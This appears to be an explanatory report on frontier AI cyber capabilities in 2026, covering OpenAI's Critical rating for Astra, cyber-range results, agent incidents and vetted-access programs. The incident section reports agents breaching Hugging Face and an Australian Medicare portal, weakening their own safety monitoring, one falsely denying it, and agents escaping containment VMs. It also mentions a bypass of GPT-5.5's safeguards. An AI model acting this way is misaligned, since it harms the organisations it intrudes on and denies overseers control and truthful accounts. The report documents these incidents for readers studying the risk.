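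Hurried patching also carries risks. Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that organizations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that this can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage, the only case for which there is evidence of this. The government and the companies saw no sign that the outages were connected, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its own.

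All this is good evidence that defenders are fixing more flaws than they could have without the models. OpenAI's totals don't measure whether defenders are suffering fewer break-ins. That summer's wave of attacks on US water systems, which Sabin describes as seemingly AI-assisted, shows that attackers were making progress too.

### The Critical rating and the April forecast

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, it expected its existing kinds of safeguards to be enough for its next models. That expectation held for a while. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the same basic combination of trained refusals, automatic monitoring and account penalties, though it tightened the details. However, AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards.

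In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it slowed the model's development to build better protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model's release on September 3, confirmed the rating. OpenAI reported that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover unknown flaws and devise new attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction.

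OpenAI wrote that it had "significantly strengthened" its protections as a result. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and more monitoring. Isolation and encryption protect against a thief copying the model or the model itself escaping, but they do little to stop a dishonest customer. The April forecast was therefore wrong within five months about both how strong the safeguards had to be and what they had to guard against.

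Outside tests support the higher rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate on the long operations in CyScenarioBench was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.4 scored 9% in the spring. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's harder suite of real products, Astra solved 39% of the challenges labeled Hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the top level, Elite.

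The strongest evidence came on December 1, in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the hardest cyber range the institute has built. The range that Claude Mythos Preview first completed in April was small and weakly defended, and its builders had planted a route to the goal. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model has to find weaknesses that the testers don't know about. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded.

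GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Luck can't explain much of that, since a model with a 78% chance of success per run would succeed in all 12 only about one time in 20. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off and no security team watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. An ordinary customer using the public version against a real company would have a much harder time. A Red customer might not, because GPT-6 Cyber is built on GPT-6 Astra and refuses far less. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience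 now.

### When the intruder is OpenAI's own agent

TAC was built to keep bad people away from dangerous models. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved no bad people at all.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were working on a task OpenAI had given them. An OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June.

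Later incidents showed that OpenAI had not solved the problem over the summer. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. On October 20 it described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

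Passport checks and security keys can't prevent any of this, because it could also happen to a verified customer with good intentions. For example, the penetration tester a dental chain hired to attack its booking website may tell her agent to leave the other company's payment page alone, but the agent may attack it anyway because that is the quickest way to finish the job.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits a researcher sets, and built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. In the test, the model gets a difficult assignment and can reach other services that are easy to break into but off limits. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked one of these services in 5.51% of runs, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%. When OpenAI added safety instructions, it observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

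This is a large improvement, and it addresses the right problem. But OpenAI ran the test itself, using a kind of temptation it had already seen. Agents could go wrong in other ways, and with heavy use even a very low failure rate can lead to regular incidents. Isolation is still necessary as a second barrier, but it is getting harder to maintain. InternetUA reports that in OpenAI's controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several flaws to break out of the small virtual machines meant to contain them.

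### Google's and Anthropic's programs

By autumn, OpenAI's main competitors had programs much like Daybreak. Google had earlier emphasized a small, cheap model for repeatedly scanning large amounts of code. In September, it launched its most advanced model, Gemini 4 Argon, to vetted defenders first. According to Shao, Google's Fairwind program gives them the model without cyber guardrails.

Anthropic moved the furthest when it folded Project Glasswing, with its hand-picked members, into the three-level Cyber Verification Program in October. A month later, Shao still used the name Glasswing when describing how Anthropic offered vetted users abilities that its public models might block.

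OpenAI also moved toward Anthropic's original position. In April, an OpenAI researcher had said that nobody should be picking winners and losers in cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI initially limited access to GPT-6 Cyber, its most dangerous model, to a short list of customers chosen from people it had already vetted. It expected to admit the rest of the vetted group within weeks.

The companies still differ in how they loosen restrictions on their models. OpenAI trains separate cyber models, while Fairwind, as Shao describes it, removes the guardrails from a general one. Daybreak Blue takes a similar approach, but it barely changed how often GPT-5.6 Sol refused advanced requests, because nearly all the refusals came from the model's training. The benefit to Google's defenders therefore depends on whether Google also reduced the refusals it had trained into Argon.
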